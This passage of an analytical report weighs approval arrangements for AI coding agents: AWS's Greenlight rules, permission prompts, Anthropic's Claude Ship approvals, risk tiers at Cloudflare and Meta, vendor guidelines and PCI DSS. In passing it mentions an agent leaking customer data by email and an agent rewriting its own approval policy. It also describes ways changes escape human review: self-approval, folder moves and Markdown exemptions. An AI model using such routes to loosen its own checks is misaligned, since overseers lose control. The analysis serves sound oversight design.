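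Garman told the re:Invent audience that an agent has no way to break a specified rule, ITWeb reported. Bice said that the proof applies only to the rules and the system that the customer has specified and modelled. It therefore doesn't show that the customer chose the right rules. Bice also said that Greenlight is one tool among several.

A language model can also introduce mistakes before the proof begins, when it turns an English sentence into a formal rule. If it turns "small refunds" into "refunds below 5,000" and the person approving the draft doesn't notice, the agent will follow the wrong limit exactly. The quality of results from a related product, which checks AI answers against a policy, depends on how well someone has defined the policy, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026).

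### Why permitted code can still be wrong

None of this would stop the change to the online shop's payment timeout. The agent edits a file on a branch where it may write, runs the tests and opens a pull request, all within its limits. The gateway can check the tool's name, the repository, the branch and the other details of the request, but those details don't include the fact that the bank sometimes takes six seconds to answer.

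The team could easily have software enforce a minimum payment timeout of ten seconds. But a person who knows enough to write that rule already knows what is wrong with the change, and the next fault will probably involve something other than a timeout.

Mathematical logic can also help find faults in code, but this requires a description of what the program should do, rather than what the agent may do. UA.News' *AWS launches Greenlight service for controlling AI agents* noted that AWS introduced its bug-finding tool, Project C2, separately from Greenlight at the same event. A company could use both and still release the faulty timeout if nobody had given either tool a description of how the bank behaves.

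The problem extends beyond code. In a case that SiliconANGLE discussed, an agent had permission to access a company's data in Salesforce, a customer-records service, and to send email. It then leaked sensitive data in an email. A rule against sending customer records outside the company might have prevented the leak, but only if someone had anticipated that the agent could combine the two permissions.

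A person who approves each action won't reliably catch such faults either. A developer who sees a request to edit a payment file will probably approve it, because they asked the agent to edit files. The merge review is a better place to notice the timeout, though how often reviewers find such faults is a separate question.

### When the rule writers miss something

People who set limits have to anticipate harm, while someone approving an action can react to something nobody expected. Anticipating harm is harder with agents because they may not recognise limits that a human colleague would take for granted, as AWS acknowledges on its security blog. A new employee who finds a command that would erase the customer database will usually ask before running it, even if no policy mentions it.

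Rules can work well even if the people who write them don't foresee every harmful request. Using the earlier figures, suppose that rules now settle 180 of the 200 daily requests and send the other 20 to the developer, who has time to read them and still catches 90% of the harmful ones. If the rules block 80 of the year's 100 harmful requests, wrongly allow ten and send ten to the developer, who misses one, then 11 get through. That is nearly as good as the alert reviewer, who let ten through, and much better than the tired one, who let 60 through.

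If the people writing the rules foresee fewer problems, the rules might block only 50 harmful requests, allow 40 and send ten to the developer. If the developer wrongly approves one of those ten, 41 get through. That is fewer than the tired reviewer lets through, but about four times as many as the alert one does. So the case for limits depends on how well the team can foresee problems and how much its reviewers' attention would otherwise decline, and few teams are likely to know either.

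Greenlight denies access by default, which protects against some things that nobody foresaw. The agent can't use a new tool or contact an unfamiliar server until someone allows it. This helps less when the agent misuses a tool that it needs for its ordinary work. For example, a coding agent has to be able to edit files to be useful.

Limits can also loosen over time. Brandwine said that employees want powerful agents with broad access, while security teams want narrow permissions. When a rule blocks legitimate work, the quickest fix is to loosen it. If nothing bad happens, the team loosens the next one more readily. This is normalization of deviance again, except that a careless approval now covers every later action of the same kind.

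Greenlight could add to this pressure. Teams can give it records of an agent's recent activity, and it proposes updates to the rules for people to approve. Someone can properly consider two proposals a month, but at 30 a week the approver is back in the position of Brandwine's nurse, with more at stake in each decision.

Limits and approvals usually work better together. AWS's guidance for agents recommends letting them read data without asking, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes, and requiring stricter approval for higher-risk operations such as deleting data. A reviewer may approve a pattern of routine operations once and let later ones proceed, but AWS warns that this changes the point at which people exercise their judgment. In June 2025, the programmer Simon Willison summarised a set of security principles that combine limited powers for agents with human confirmation of critical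 actions. Amazon added senior-engineer reviews for AI-assisted changes after outages on its retail site, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*.

### Who answers when nobody approved

If an agent causes an outage while working within its limits, the log has no approver's name for the action. Brandwine calls for "accountability end to end", meaning that whoever deployed the agent is responsible for a script it writes and runs, even if they never saw it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre similarly advises organisations to name the people responsible for their agents and keep records of what the agents do, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026).

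Naming one responsible person is hard because several people may have had a part in the decision. A developer starts the agent, the security team approves its limits, and a manager has chosen the product. After an outage, the developer can say that the rules allowed the action, and the security team can say that nobody mentioned this use of the tool. The vendor can point to the customer's rules. Bice described agent safety as a responsibility that AWS shares with its customers, with AWS providing the service and customers choosing the rules.

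The company may also blame whichever employee is nearest. The newsletter Last Week in AWS accused Amazon of putting more effort into defending the reputation of its AI tools than that of its engineers. Its author admitted to not having used Kiro at scale, so this is a criticism of Amazon's public behavior rather than evidence about the tool. Still, a developer might reasonably hesitate to accept responsibility for an agent whose limits someone else controls.

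Supporters of limits can reply that approving every step often gives only the appearance of responsibility. IBM has warned that putting humans in the loop can amount to "liability laundering", as The Next Web reported, and has called instead for human accountability at every stage of AI development. The person who sets an agent's limits makes far fewer decisions than a developer who clicks through 200 requests a day, and so has time to think about each one.

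That reply is convincing when a better rule could have prevented the harm. If an agent deleted a database because a rule still allowed it to, colleagues can ask the rule's owner why the rule allowed that. This requires the company to name an owner for each agent and each set of rules, and to give those owners the authority to narrow the limits or stop the agent.

The reply is much weaker for the payment timeout. The person who let the agent edit files on a branch didn't decide how long to wait for the bank, so if the change merges without a reviewer, only the agent has decided that. Naming the person who deployed the agent gives customers someone to complain to, but it doesn't mean anyone considered the change before it reached them.

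Customers also need to know that the limits work. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at Forrester, told Observer that customers who get their infrastructure, agent software and security controls from one provider still need ways to test those controls independently. She said large companies will run agents on several clouds and services, and she doubted that the industry had fully worked out how to govern them together. An agent that stays within its limits on AWS may have much broader access elsewhere.

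### Fewer decisions, closer to the finished work

Brandwine's argument is strongest at the first of the five gates, where an agent may ask permission for small actions hundreds of times a day. Running the agent on a sealed-off test machine with firm limits can remove the need for most of those requests, and the team can create another machine if the agent breaks it.

The case for setting limits is less persuasive at the merge, because a reviewer there makes fewer decisions and judges a finished piece of work. Gabe Goodhart, the chief architect of AI open innovation at IBM, makes a similar distinction. On new projects, he gives coding agents almost complete freedom inside the repository and goes off to do something else. But he always makes the commits himself, to force himself to take ownership of what he considers finished.

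Goodhart is one experienced engineer who decides how much work his agents do. A reviewer who receives 60 pull requests a day from other people's agents may become as careless as someone clicking through permission prompts. How carefully people review probably depends more on the number of decisions and the time available for each than on whether they are approving commands or pull requests.

AWS's *re:Invent 2025*, a summary of a conference session on human approval, sensibly advises customers to start cautiously and track measurements that show when an approval step is no longer needed. Choosing those measurements is difficult, though. If a reviewer hasn't rejected a pull request for three months, the agents may be doing excellent work or the reviewer may have stopped reading. To find out, the team would have to compare how often the approved changes later caused trouble with how often similar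 changes did after someone had examined them carefully.

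## The case for letting an agent approve routine changes

A team can also write down which kinds of pull request an AI system may approve, and have people review the rest. Reviewers then have fewer changes to read and more time for each. The danger is that a risky change may be misclassified as routine and reach the main branch without human review.

Anthropic moved towards this policy during 2026. In March it previewed Code Review, a group of agents that look for bugs in pull requests but leave approval to people, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026). Code output per Anthropic engineer had tripled in a year, and customers were telling the company that many pull requests were skimmed rather than read carefully. On 23 November Anthropic launched Claude Ship, which includes an agent that can approve pull requests itself.

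### The three parts of Claude Ship

Claude Ship combines Code Review with two agents still in beta, PR Steward and Claude Approvals, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026). Code Review compares a pull request with the rest of the code from several angles, tries to disprove its own findings and posts those it can't disprove. Customers choose a quick, standard or deep review for each repository.

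PR Steward is a coding agent that works on pull requests someone has already opened. It repairs failing tests, resolves conflicts with other people's changes and responds to review comments. After each push it posts a note explaining what it changed and how to undo it, and a developer can stop it with a comment. Anthropic designed it not to approve or merge anything.

A reviewing agent and a fixing agent can go back and forth for a long time. On Anthropic's Claude Code team, one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). Customers can set monthly spending limits on both agents, but a developer who comes back in the morning to a change with dozens of new edits still has to work out what the change now does.

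Claude Approvals is an approval agent that follows a policy the team keeps in its repository, in `.claude/approvals.yml`. Each rule specifies a set of files, how many people must approve changes to them, and whether Claude may approve or only comment. According to Anthropic's documentation page, *Claude Approvals*, a rule can also have conditions, such as the number of lines changed, who opened the pull request, or a model's judgment of how risky the change is. If several rules match a change, the strictest one applies. Conditions can't depend on test results, so the team has to keep the tests as a separate required check.

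Developers can also start much of this process themselves by typing `/ship` in Claude Code. According to Osmani's *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (2026), the command commits the developer's work, opens a pull request in their name, reviews it, fixes the problems it considers valid and watches the pull request for up to seven days. The name on the pull request affects how Claude Approvals counts people.

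### How a change merges with nobody involved

Claude Approvals adds a check to each pull request it evaluates, and the check's title shows whose approval is still missing. The check blocks a merge only if the team makes it required on GitHub. Where the policy allows, Claude also posts an approving review, which GitHub can count towards the number branch protection requires. If a team required "one approving review" years ago and meant a colleague's, Claude's review may now meet that requirement.

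Anthropic's training material *ai in the pr review loop* warns that separating the author of a change from its approver works only if branch protection requires a person's approval. Requiring a set number of approvals doesn't ensure that. It recommends requiring a review from code owners, the people a team has listed as responsible for particular files.

With GitHub's automatic merging switched on and a suitable policy, a change can go from pull request to merged code without a person touching it, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) noted. With continuous deployment, the change then goes straight to customers.

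Anthropic lists some less obvious ways for a change to avoid human review, including one that is easy to set up by accident. A rule that lets Claude approve changes doesn't start a Code Review by itself, so Claude can approve a change only because it matched the rule, without any person or agent having examined it. To prevent this, the team has to add a condition to the rule that Code Review passes first.

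### Three changes under one policy

Suppose the online shop writes the policy below, described here in words rather than in the file's format. The shop's branch protection requires the automated tests and the Claude Approvals check to pass. It doesn't require a separate human review, and automatic merging is on.

| Files | People who must approve | May Claude approve? |
|---|---|---|
| Help pages | None | Yes, once Code Review passes |
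| Shop code, including checkout and payments | One | No |
| Login code | Two | No |
| The policy file and other repository settings | Two | No |

The first change corrects a help page that gives the wrong number of days for a refund. An agent opens the pull request from its own account. Code Review finds no problems, and the rule doesn't require human approval for this change. Claude approves it, and GitHub merges it a few minutes later. If the new number is also wrong, customers will see it until somebody complains, but the mistake is annoying rather than hard to fix.

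Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) recounts a similar example that Anthropic gives from its own work. Some documentation had misled a customer about what data an administrator's key could retrieve. A product manager asked another Anthropic agent, Claude Tag, whether anyone was already fixing the documentation, and the agent opened a pull request. Code Review found no blocking problem, a documentation reviewer signed off, and the change passed Claude Approvals and merged that evening. The shop's policy has no step like the documentation reviewer's sign-off.

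The second change is an ordinary feature that lets customers add a gift message at checkout. A developer asks Claude Code to write it and then types `/ship`, which makes the developer the author of the pull request. The rule requires one person, but under Anthropic's system that person can be the author, so nobody else has to read the code. A shop that wants a colleague to review it would need a rule that requires someone who isn't an author.

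The third change keeps customers logged in for longer. It touches the login code, so it needs two people to approve it, and since the author can be one of them, it needs only one colleague. If the developer adds a help-page correction to the same pull request, the strictest rule covers all of it. For the same reason, if the shop took the precaution of requiring one person's approval for every file, it would accidentally override the exemption for help pages, and Claude could no longer approve those changes alone.

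The shortened payment timeout would fall under the rule for shop code, so the developer who asked for it could be the only person to see it. A rule based on size would be worse. If it exempted changes of fewer than ten lines, this one-number change would merge without any person seeing it.

A risk classifier, a model that sorts changes by risk, has a better chance of flagging the change than a reviewer has of finding the fault. The reviewer has to know that the bank sometimes takes six seconds to answer, while the classifier only has to recognise payment code to send the change to a colleague. The best argument for sorting changes by risk is that a classifier can be useful with much less information than a reviewer would need.

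### How Anthropic sorts its own changes

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026, with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt) describes how the team reviews its code, about 90% of which Claude writes. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, without a rise in reverts or incidents.

Anthropic moved towards agent approval because of the volume of changes. In the company's main repository, which is separate from Claude Code's, the number of changes rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September. If people spent five minutes reviewing each of 30,000 changes, the work would take 2,500 hours, which would fill an eight-hour day for more than 300 people.

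@IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術* describes how the team uses a classifier to sort changes into three tiers. Low-risk changes include documentation, wording, features for employees only, and additions that the team can switch off with a feature flag. They need no human approval if they pass the automated code and security reviews. Ordinary product changes need approval from one person, as do changes to sensitive parts such as the program that installs updates. The riskiest code needs approval from two people. A second classifier can trigger a request for another person's approval even when the tier doesn't require it.

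Every finding from the automated reviews blocks the merge until someone fixes it or closes it with a reason. GitHub's tests then run again on the latest main branch with the change added, which catches changes that work separately but fail together. New features usually go to Anthropic's employees first, then to users who receive early releases, then to everyone else. The author and an on-call engineer watch for problems.

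These later steps limit the damage when a fault gets through. A customer who copies Anthropic's tiers but releases every change to everyone at once takes a bigger risk than Anthropic does.

Whether it helps to exempt routine changes from human review depends on how many faulty changes are misclassified as routine. Suppose, with invented figures, that a team merges 1,000 changes a week, 50 of them have a serious fault that the automated checks miss, and hurried reviewers catch 40% of those. Thirty faulty changes get through. Now suppose a classifier exempts half of the changes from review, including five of the faulty ones. With twice as long for each remaining change, the reviewers catch 60% of the other 45 faulty changes and miss 18. Together with the five that nobody reviewed, 23 faulty changes get through instead of 30.

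If the classifier wrongly passes 20 faulty changes instead of five, the reviewers see 30 and miss 12, so 32 get through in total. The team has made things slightly worse, even though its reviewers feel they are doing a better job, which is true of the changes they see.

### Cloudflare and other companies

In April 2026, Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for other companies' websites, described a code review system for its own engineers. The system sorts changes into risk tiers and uses up to seven specialist AI reviewers. A coordinator combines their findings and can approve or block the change.

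Several specialist reviewers should find more problems than one generalist, but they also raise more false alarms. If each of seven reviewers wrongly objects to 5% of sound changes, and their mistakes are independent, then about 30% of sound changes will get at least one objection (1 − 0.95⁷). Engineers would soon learn to ignore a system like that. A coordinator that removes duplicates and weak findings can keep the extra reviewers useful, but it may also remove a correct warning that only one reviewer raised.

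If an agent can block a change, someone needs the power to overrule it, especially during an outage, when a mistaken objection may delay the repair. Each override has to leave a record. If a team overrides the agent several times a day, either the agent is reviewing poorly or engineers have started ignoring valid objections, and the record should help the team tell which.

Meta faced similar pressure. *RADAR at Meta* (2026) reports that the number of changes per developer rose by 51% while reviewers' capacity stayed flat. Meta's RADAR system sends low-risk changes to automated approval and the others to people. Smaller vendors now sell the same arrangement. cubic can approve changes that it classifies as low-risk and free of problems, but the feature is off until the customer chooses a policy. The tool in Augment Code's *Risk Analyzer* approves low-risk changes with a short justification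 and gives people a note on what to look at in the rest.

The software company Assembled found that a very safe category of changes may be too small to help (*Code review bottlenecks*). It first let an agent approve pull requests that changed only tests. This worked, but there were so few of these pull requests each week that the policy made no noticeable difference to the queue. The company then widened the policy and had models from OpenAI and Anthropic review each change separately. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) points out that at Anthropic, by contrast, every reviewing agent is Claude, so the writer and the reviewer may share blind spots.

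Assembled's experience probably applies widely. Little depends on help pages and tests, which makes them safe to exempt from human approval but also means they are only part of the work. A team that wants much shorter queues has to let agents approve more important changes.

### Twice the merges and more reverts

Anthropic supports its approach with two figures. From June to September, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team later reverted fell by more than 40%, according to Wang. The total number of failures probably still rose, because the team merged so many more pull requests.

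If merges exactly doubled and the revert rate fell to 60% of its old level, the number of reverts rose by 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). For example, a hypothetical team that merged 1,000 changes in June and reverted 5% of them would have 50 reverts. If it merged 2,000 in September and reverted 3%, it would have 60.

Anthropic says "more than" for both figures, so the exact ratio could be higher or lower than 1.2. If merges at least doubled, the revert rate would have to fall by at least half for the number of reverts to stay level. Anthropic would probably have reported a fall that large, so the number of reverts likely rose, though this isn't certain.

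Both ways of counting are legitimate. Someone deciding whether to trust an average change should look at the rate, which improved a great deal. A customer who loses work whenever Claude Code breaks cares about the total. The total also matters for Wang's measure of success, human time, because that includes time spent repairing what bad code breaks. Twenty per cent more reverts may mean more repair work, but the team could still save time overall if reviewing time fell by more than repair time rose.

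The revert rate can also fall without the code getting better. Suppose the team had split the same 1,000 changes into 2,000 smaller ones, with the same 50 faults among them. It would still make 50 reverts, but the rate would drop from 5% to 2.5%. Agents can easily produce many small pull requests, so anyone comparing June with September needs to know whether the typical change stayed the same size.

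Some faults also don't lead to a revert. The Claude Code team can turn a feature off with a flag or repair it with a new change, and neither counts as a revert. If the team used flags more over the summer, its revert rate would have fallen even with just as many faults. The rate also leaves out faults that nobody has noticed. Changes merged in late September had been in use for only a few weeks when Anthropic published the figures in mid-October, so some of their faults may have been found later.

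The figures are Anthropic's own, and nobody outside the company has checked them, as The Tech Portal pointed out. Anthropic had no control group, such as a similar team that kept human approval for every change. It was also changing its models and its review process during those months, so better code from a newer model could account for some or all of the fall.

Even if Anthropic's process caused the whole improvement, the figures wouldn't show that agents can safely approve changes alone, because those figures cover all three tiers, including changes that one or two people approved. Anthropic quotes them when describing Code Review, and calls Claude's review one layer of a broader process. A customer deciding whether to let Claude approve routine changes would learn more by comparing the revert and incident rates in the lowest tier with the rates for similar changes that a person approved.

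### Watching before trusting

Anthropic recommends that most customers start Claude Ship in an observe-only mode "to build confidence" before making its check compulsory, according to ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*. Anthropic also warns that Claude Ship may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities.

In observe mode, the check shows what the policy would have decided, while the team keeps approving changes as before. The most useful cases are those where Claude would have approved a change but a person asked for revisions. Some of these disagreements will be matters of taste, but if one involves a real fault, the team learns that its policy would have missed it, without any harm to customers.

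A trial without faults is weaker evidence than it seems. If none of 300 routine changes turns out to be faulty, the team can be about 95% confident that the true fault rate is below 1%. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of changes, so showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 changes without a fault. A team that makes 40 routine changes a week would reach 300 in under two months but would need almost a year and a half to reach 3,000, and by then it would probably be using a different model. The calculation also assumes that someone would have noticed any fault.

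Observation can show that a policy is good enough for help pages, where a fault in one change out of a hundred does little harm. Payment code needs a much lower fault rate, which would take far too long to confirm by observation.

### Who may change the policy

Coding agents can edit a policy kept in the repository like any other file. An agent whose work is held up by the two-person rule might propose a policy without that rule.

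Anthropic's main safeguard is that Claude Approvals reads the policy from the default branch, usually main, and not from the pull request. If an agent proposes a looser policy, that change must meet the existing policy before it can merge and take effect.

This works only if the old policy strictly limits changes to itself, which is why the shop's policy requires two people for changes to its own file. *We don't require human review on most PRs anymore* describes a team that takes the same precaution by treating its criteria for sorting changes as high-risk, so a person other than the author must approve any change to them. The team also needs branch protection that stops agents from pushing a new policy straight to the main branch.

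The `/ship` command adds some protection. According to Osmani, it will not commit changes to files that set rules, including everything in the folder that holds the approval policy, so the developer has to commit those by hand. But an agent could still commit them without using `/ship` if its permissions allowed.

Osmani's list includes `CLAUDE.md` and `REVIEW.md`, which look like ordinary documentation because they are Markdown files, but contain instructions for the agents that write and review code. If a team lets Claude approve changes to all Markdown files, it may let Claude approve new instructions for its own reviewer.

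Claude Approvals is also easier to turn on than some security teams would like. Once an organisation meets Anthropic's requirements, anyone who can merge a policy file into the default branch can turn it on. An owner of the organisation's Claude account can turn it off everywhere, and it then stays off even if someone merges another policy file.

A policy can also weaken without anyone editing it. Suppose a developer asks an agent to tidy the shop's folders, and the agent moves the login code into the folder with the rest of the shop code. A colleague has to approve that pull request because it touches the login files, but it looks harmless because no line of the program has changed. Once it is merged, the two-person rule no longer matches any files, so the next change to the login code needs only one person, who can be its author.

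## The case for vendor guidelines that each customer may apply or not

A vendor can also let its customers decide how approval works. It publishes advice on reviewing agent-written code and supplies settings that can enforce the advice, and each company chooses which to use. Most vendors of coding agents do this to some extent. Even Anthropic, which sells an agent that can approve changes, has the customer write the policy that determines which changes the agent can approve.

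### AWS's seven risks

AWS published its advice on its security blog as a control framework for coding agents from any vendor. The framework lists seven risks, starting with the most serious. The first is prompt injection (R001), in which an outsider hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a bug report. The others are leaked data and overly broad permissions (R002), uncontrolled changes reaching production (R003), unsafe third-party components (R004), too much access to outside systems (R005), code that looks right but isn't (R006) and changes that nobody asked for (R007).

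An agent can copy the same flaw into many repositories before anyone notices, which adds to the older risk of unreviewed code reaching production. To address R003, AWS recommends branch protection that requires approval of pull requests, security checks before each commit, and isolated environments from which agents can't push to protected branches. It qualifies the first recommendation by saying that automated checks alone "might suffice" for many low-risk paths, while riskier changes need human approval. Elsewhere in the framework, AWS recommends human approval for most pull requests and says that lower-risk ones might qualify for fully automated approval "as tooling matures".

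AWS leaves customers to define the low-risk path. It mentions boilerplate at one end of the range and security-sensitive code or new business logic at the other, but doesn't classify what falls in between. One company could require a person to approve everything except documentation, another could require approval only for login and payment code, and both could say they follow AWS's advice.

The advice is also imprecise about scanners, the tools that search code for known weaknesses. AWS first tells customers to block deployment for any critical or high-severity finding, then says to block deployment for critical findings and ask for a justification of high-severity ones. Customers can follow either rule, but AWS would have to choose one if it enforced the framework.

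AWS treats human review as a secondary control because reviewers can miss things. It suggests moving some of their effort to the specification, a document that a person reviews before the agent writes any code. For a bug fix, the specification lists what must keep working. Someone writing that list for the online shop's payment timeout would have had to think about which payments must still go through. They would be more likely to remember the slow bank then than when reviewing a code change that lowers the timeout from 30 to 5.

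The framework ends with suggestions for the first week: write security instructions for the agent, add scanners, adjust both as results come in, and remember that developers remain accountable. The list doesn't include an approval gate, so a customer could do everything on it and still let agents' changes merge without a person's approval.

### GitLab's questions

In its July 2026 guidance, GitLab asks customers to decide which parts of code review, testing and deployment an agent may complete alone and which need sign-off from a named person. Its checklist calls for documented human checkpoints in all three areas, but customers decide where to put them and which changes must stop there.

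GitLab is firmer about who should decide, recommending one policy for the whole organisation instead of leaving the matter to each team's habits. It also recommends linking every agent to the person who gave it the task, and checking that both have permission before the agent gets access to anything. It advises companies to keep structured records of approvals and exceptions, including which version of the policy applied, so that a later reviewer can see why someone allowed an unusual change. GitLab also suggests measuring how often its controls pause an agent's action and how often someone then blocks or alters that action.

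### Advice, defaults and limits

A vendor can recommend a control, switch it on by default, or build it in so that the customer can't remove it. Vendors' public statements don't always make clear which of these they mean.

AWS recommends, but does not require, that customers protect all their branches. The setting that would enforce this is on the code host, and GitHub lets one rule cover every branch in a repository. But if every branch accepted changes only through pull requests, the agent would have trouble saving work to its own branch, so a team still has to choose which branches to protect and how.

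Kiro's request for authorization is a default, and descriptions of that default differ. After an outage in December 2025, AWS said that Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action", according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. That may have been accurate for the version then in use, but in August 2026, Kiro's *Autopilot* described a default mode in which the agent edits files and runs commands without asking at each step. By November, the mode had been renamed "Accept file changes", and Kiro's *Permissions* said that the agent edits and deletes files without asking but asks before running commands. In the web version, which runs in an isolated environment, the agent takes every action without asking by default.

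A developer can also weaken a default gradually, by permanently allowing commands as prompts appear. When Kiro asks to run a command, the developer can choose to always allow it, and the command-line version then offers up to three options that differ in how many commands they cover. For `git stash pop`, which restores unfinished work, the broadest option allows every command that begins with `git`, including `git push`. Kiro recommends the narrowest option that covers the repeated task, but a developer tired of prompts has a reason to choose the broadest.

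Administrators can take some of these choices away from developers. Since June 2026, they have been able to turn on a setting that stops GitHub's Copilot tools from skipping permission prompts, according to GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026). Google's coding tool Gemini CLI instead gives business customers secure defaults automatically, and only administrators can change them, according to Gemini CLI's *Enterprise Admin Controls*.

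Kiro also has limits that no customer can remove. For example, the agent can't write to the files that hold its own permissions. These limits mostly keep the agent from changing its own controls, and none of them requires a person to approve a merge. Kiro's web agent can't push directly to a protected branch, according to Kiro's *GitHub*, but the customer decides whether to protect any branch.

| Control and date | Starting position | Who can change it | Source |
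|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval of most pull requests | Advice | The customer can ignore it | AWS |
| Protection of all branches | Advice; off until a team adds a rule | Repository administrators | GitHub |
| Kiro's prompt before commands, November 2026 | On in the desktop editor | The developer, unless an administrator enforces it | Kiro |
| Ban on skipping prompts in Copilot tools, June 2026 | Off | Company administrators | GitHub |
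| Gemini CLI's business controls | On | Company administrators | Gemini CLI |
| Ban on Kiro editing its own permission files, November 2026 | On | Only the vendor | Kiro |

Even the last kind of control remains only as long as the vendor keeps it. In June 2026, AWS listed among DevOps Agent's protections that its tools couldn't change a customer's systems, except to open tickets and support cases. In August, AWS introduced directed actions, which made that limit optional. A company that had relied on the limit would now need its own rule to keep it.

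### Who pays for a bad merge

Cloud providers split security duties with their customers under what they call a shared responsibility model. Broadly, the provider protects the buildings, machines and basic services, while the customer decides who gets access and how to configure what it rents.

AWS takes responsibility for DevOps Agent's infrastructure, its built-in tools and the data it retrieves. The customer is responsible for who can use the agent, what permissions it has, any tools the customer adds, and whether the logs and tickets the agent reads come from trustworthy sources.

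Suppose the agent reviews a change to the online shop and recommends a standard deployment, a developer merges the change, and a fault in it stops customers from paying. If an attacker had broken into one of the agent's built-in tools and altered the report, the failure would fall under AWS's duties. If the attacker had instead planted instructions in a log the agent reads, AWS could point to the customer's duty to use trusted data, and the customer could reply that AWS promises safeguards against such attacks. But if the agent simply misjudged the change, neither AWS's list of duties nor the customer's covers the mistake. AWS wrote the model to divide up security duties and doesn't promise that the agent's advice will be right. In practice the shop would bear the loss, because its developer merged the change.

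Kiro's documentation is blunter, telling users "You are responsible for all actions performed by Kiro" in a warning not to approve all tool requests automatically in production. But the contract, not the help page, determines who pays. Contracts for business software commonly exclude lost profits and cap the vendor's liability, often at about a year's fees. Under such a cap, a shop that paid $12,000 a year and lost $1 million could recover at most 1.2% of its loss, even if it proved that the vendor was at fault.

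AWS indemnifies Kiro's subscribers against claims that the agent's code infringes someone else's intellectual property, but that wouldn't help a shop that couldn't take payments.

It makes some sense for the customer to bear most of the loss, because the customer decides whether anyone reviews the change. But the vendor is better placed to know how often its agent is wrong, and the customer needs that figure to set sensible approval requirements. AWS gives no error rates in its framework, so customers have to estimate the risk from their own experience with the agent.

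### Why customers might choose better than vendors

The best argument for optional guidelines is that the right amount of review depends on facts a vendor doesn't have. The vendor may know roughly how often its agent's changes are faulty, but it doesn't know whether the agent is working on a hospital's prescription system or an office lunch poll, and a mandatory approval step would delay both equally.

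Customers also differ in their other safeguards against faulty code. One may have thorough tests, staged rollouts and an engineer on call, while another has a single programmer who doesn't monitor the code after deploying it. The second needs careful human review before the merge much more than the first does.

The right approval rules may also change quickly. AWS expects the kinds of work that agents struggle with to change as models improve. Under optional guidelines, a customer can loosen its rule for test code one month and tighten its rule for payments the next, without waiting for a vendor to change a limit for everyone.

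Compulsory gates can also fail in practice. AWS warns that teams find ways around controls that cause too much friction. A developer who doesn't want to wait for a colleague can copy the agent's work and submit it as their own. They can also ask a friend to approve it unread, because the vendor can't ensure that approvers think about the change.

### The companies that most need a gate

The main objection is that the companies that most need human approval may be the least likely to require it. Choosing which changes need review takes much the same knowledge as reviewing them. A two-person start-up whose founders can't read the code their agent writes may never have heard of branch protection, while a bank that has employed security engineers for decades will read the framework and probably already had most of the controls.

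A company that chooses whether to apply the guidelines doesn't bear all the harm when its code fails. If a shop skips review and leaks card numbers, its shoppers and their banks suffer too, and they had no say in the choice. The argument from customer choice works best for faults that hurt only the company that made the choice, such as an internal report that fails to load.

A vendor could answer much of this objection by turning the approval gate on by default and letting customers turn it off. An experienced team would spend a few minutes changing the setting, while a team that had never thought about review would still have the gate. But vendors have to choose defaults carefully, because people learn to turn off a default that is too strict, and an "always allow" option makes that easy.

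Amazon's experience partly supports the objectors. CRN reported that after the December outage, Amazon introduced "mandatory peer review for production access" for its staff. A company that knows its systems unusually well decided that its engineers shouldn't be free to skip that check. Supporters of customer choice can reply that Amazon imposed the rule on itself, after learning where it needed one.

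The number of companies that have such rules is hard to establish. In GitLab's own research with more than 1,500 developers and technology leaders, 73% were concerned about whether they could maintain their code in the long term. In the same research, 86% agreed that without clear governance, AI-generated code can add to technical debt, the future work that shortcuts in the code create, faster than traditional development does. GitLab also reports that 92% of professionals in its field have some difficulty governing AI-generated code.

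GitLab sells tools for governing agents, so it benefits when people worry about this. The figures also measure opinions and difficulties, so a company could be among the 92% because it enforces a strict rule and finds it slow, or because it has no rule at all. Code hosts could answer the question better from their own records by counting how many repositories that accept agents' pull requests require a person to approve them.

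### Whether an auditor would accept an agent's approval

Outside rules narrow the choice for some companies. Companies that take card payments must follow PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard. If they review their own software by hand before release, requirement 6.2.3.1 applies. Someone other than the author, with knowledge of code review and secure coding, must review each change, and management must approve it before release (version 4.0.1, from an unofficial copy, WithPCI's *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software*). The *Custom Application Code Change Reviews Policy* of Stanford University's technology department (UIT) also requires a reviewer other than the author for its payment software.

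An agent's approval almost certainly can't replace management's. The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles* says AI systems are unsuitable for "management-level authorization or approvals" because they can't accept responsibility. The council, an industry body that maintains a security standard for payment card data, describes these principles as guidance, but adds that using AI doesn't remove the duty to meet the standard.

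The principles still let an AI system write, test and deploy software, give input to an approval decision, and act once a person has approved. It may even cut off part of a network during an attack without waiting for anyone. The council says that the process from creation to deployment shouldn't be fully automated and that there should always be a "human-in-the-loop". It describes this as a person who is involved in the process and responsible for overseeing it from end to end, which could also describe someone on the loop.

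The council also accepts that, after a risk analysis, a responsible person might give blanket approval for an AI system to install patches, instead of approving each machine separately. This probably doesn't extend to a manager approving a whole category of routine code changes once, because Requirement 6.2.3.1 concerns software written for the company, and under it management must approve the changes themselves. A company that wants to rely on blanket approval for code changes should ask its PCI assessor first.

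A company that used only automated reviews to avoid the requirement, whose wording covers manual ones, would still need approval. The PCI Security Standards Council points out that the standard's rules on managing changes, which include approval and a record that auditors can check, apply equally to AI systems.

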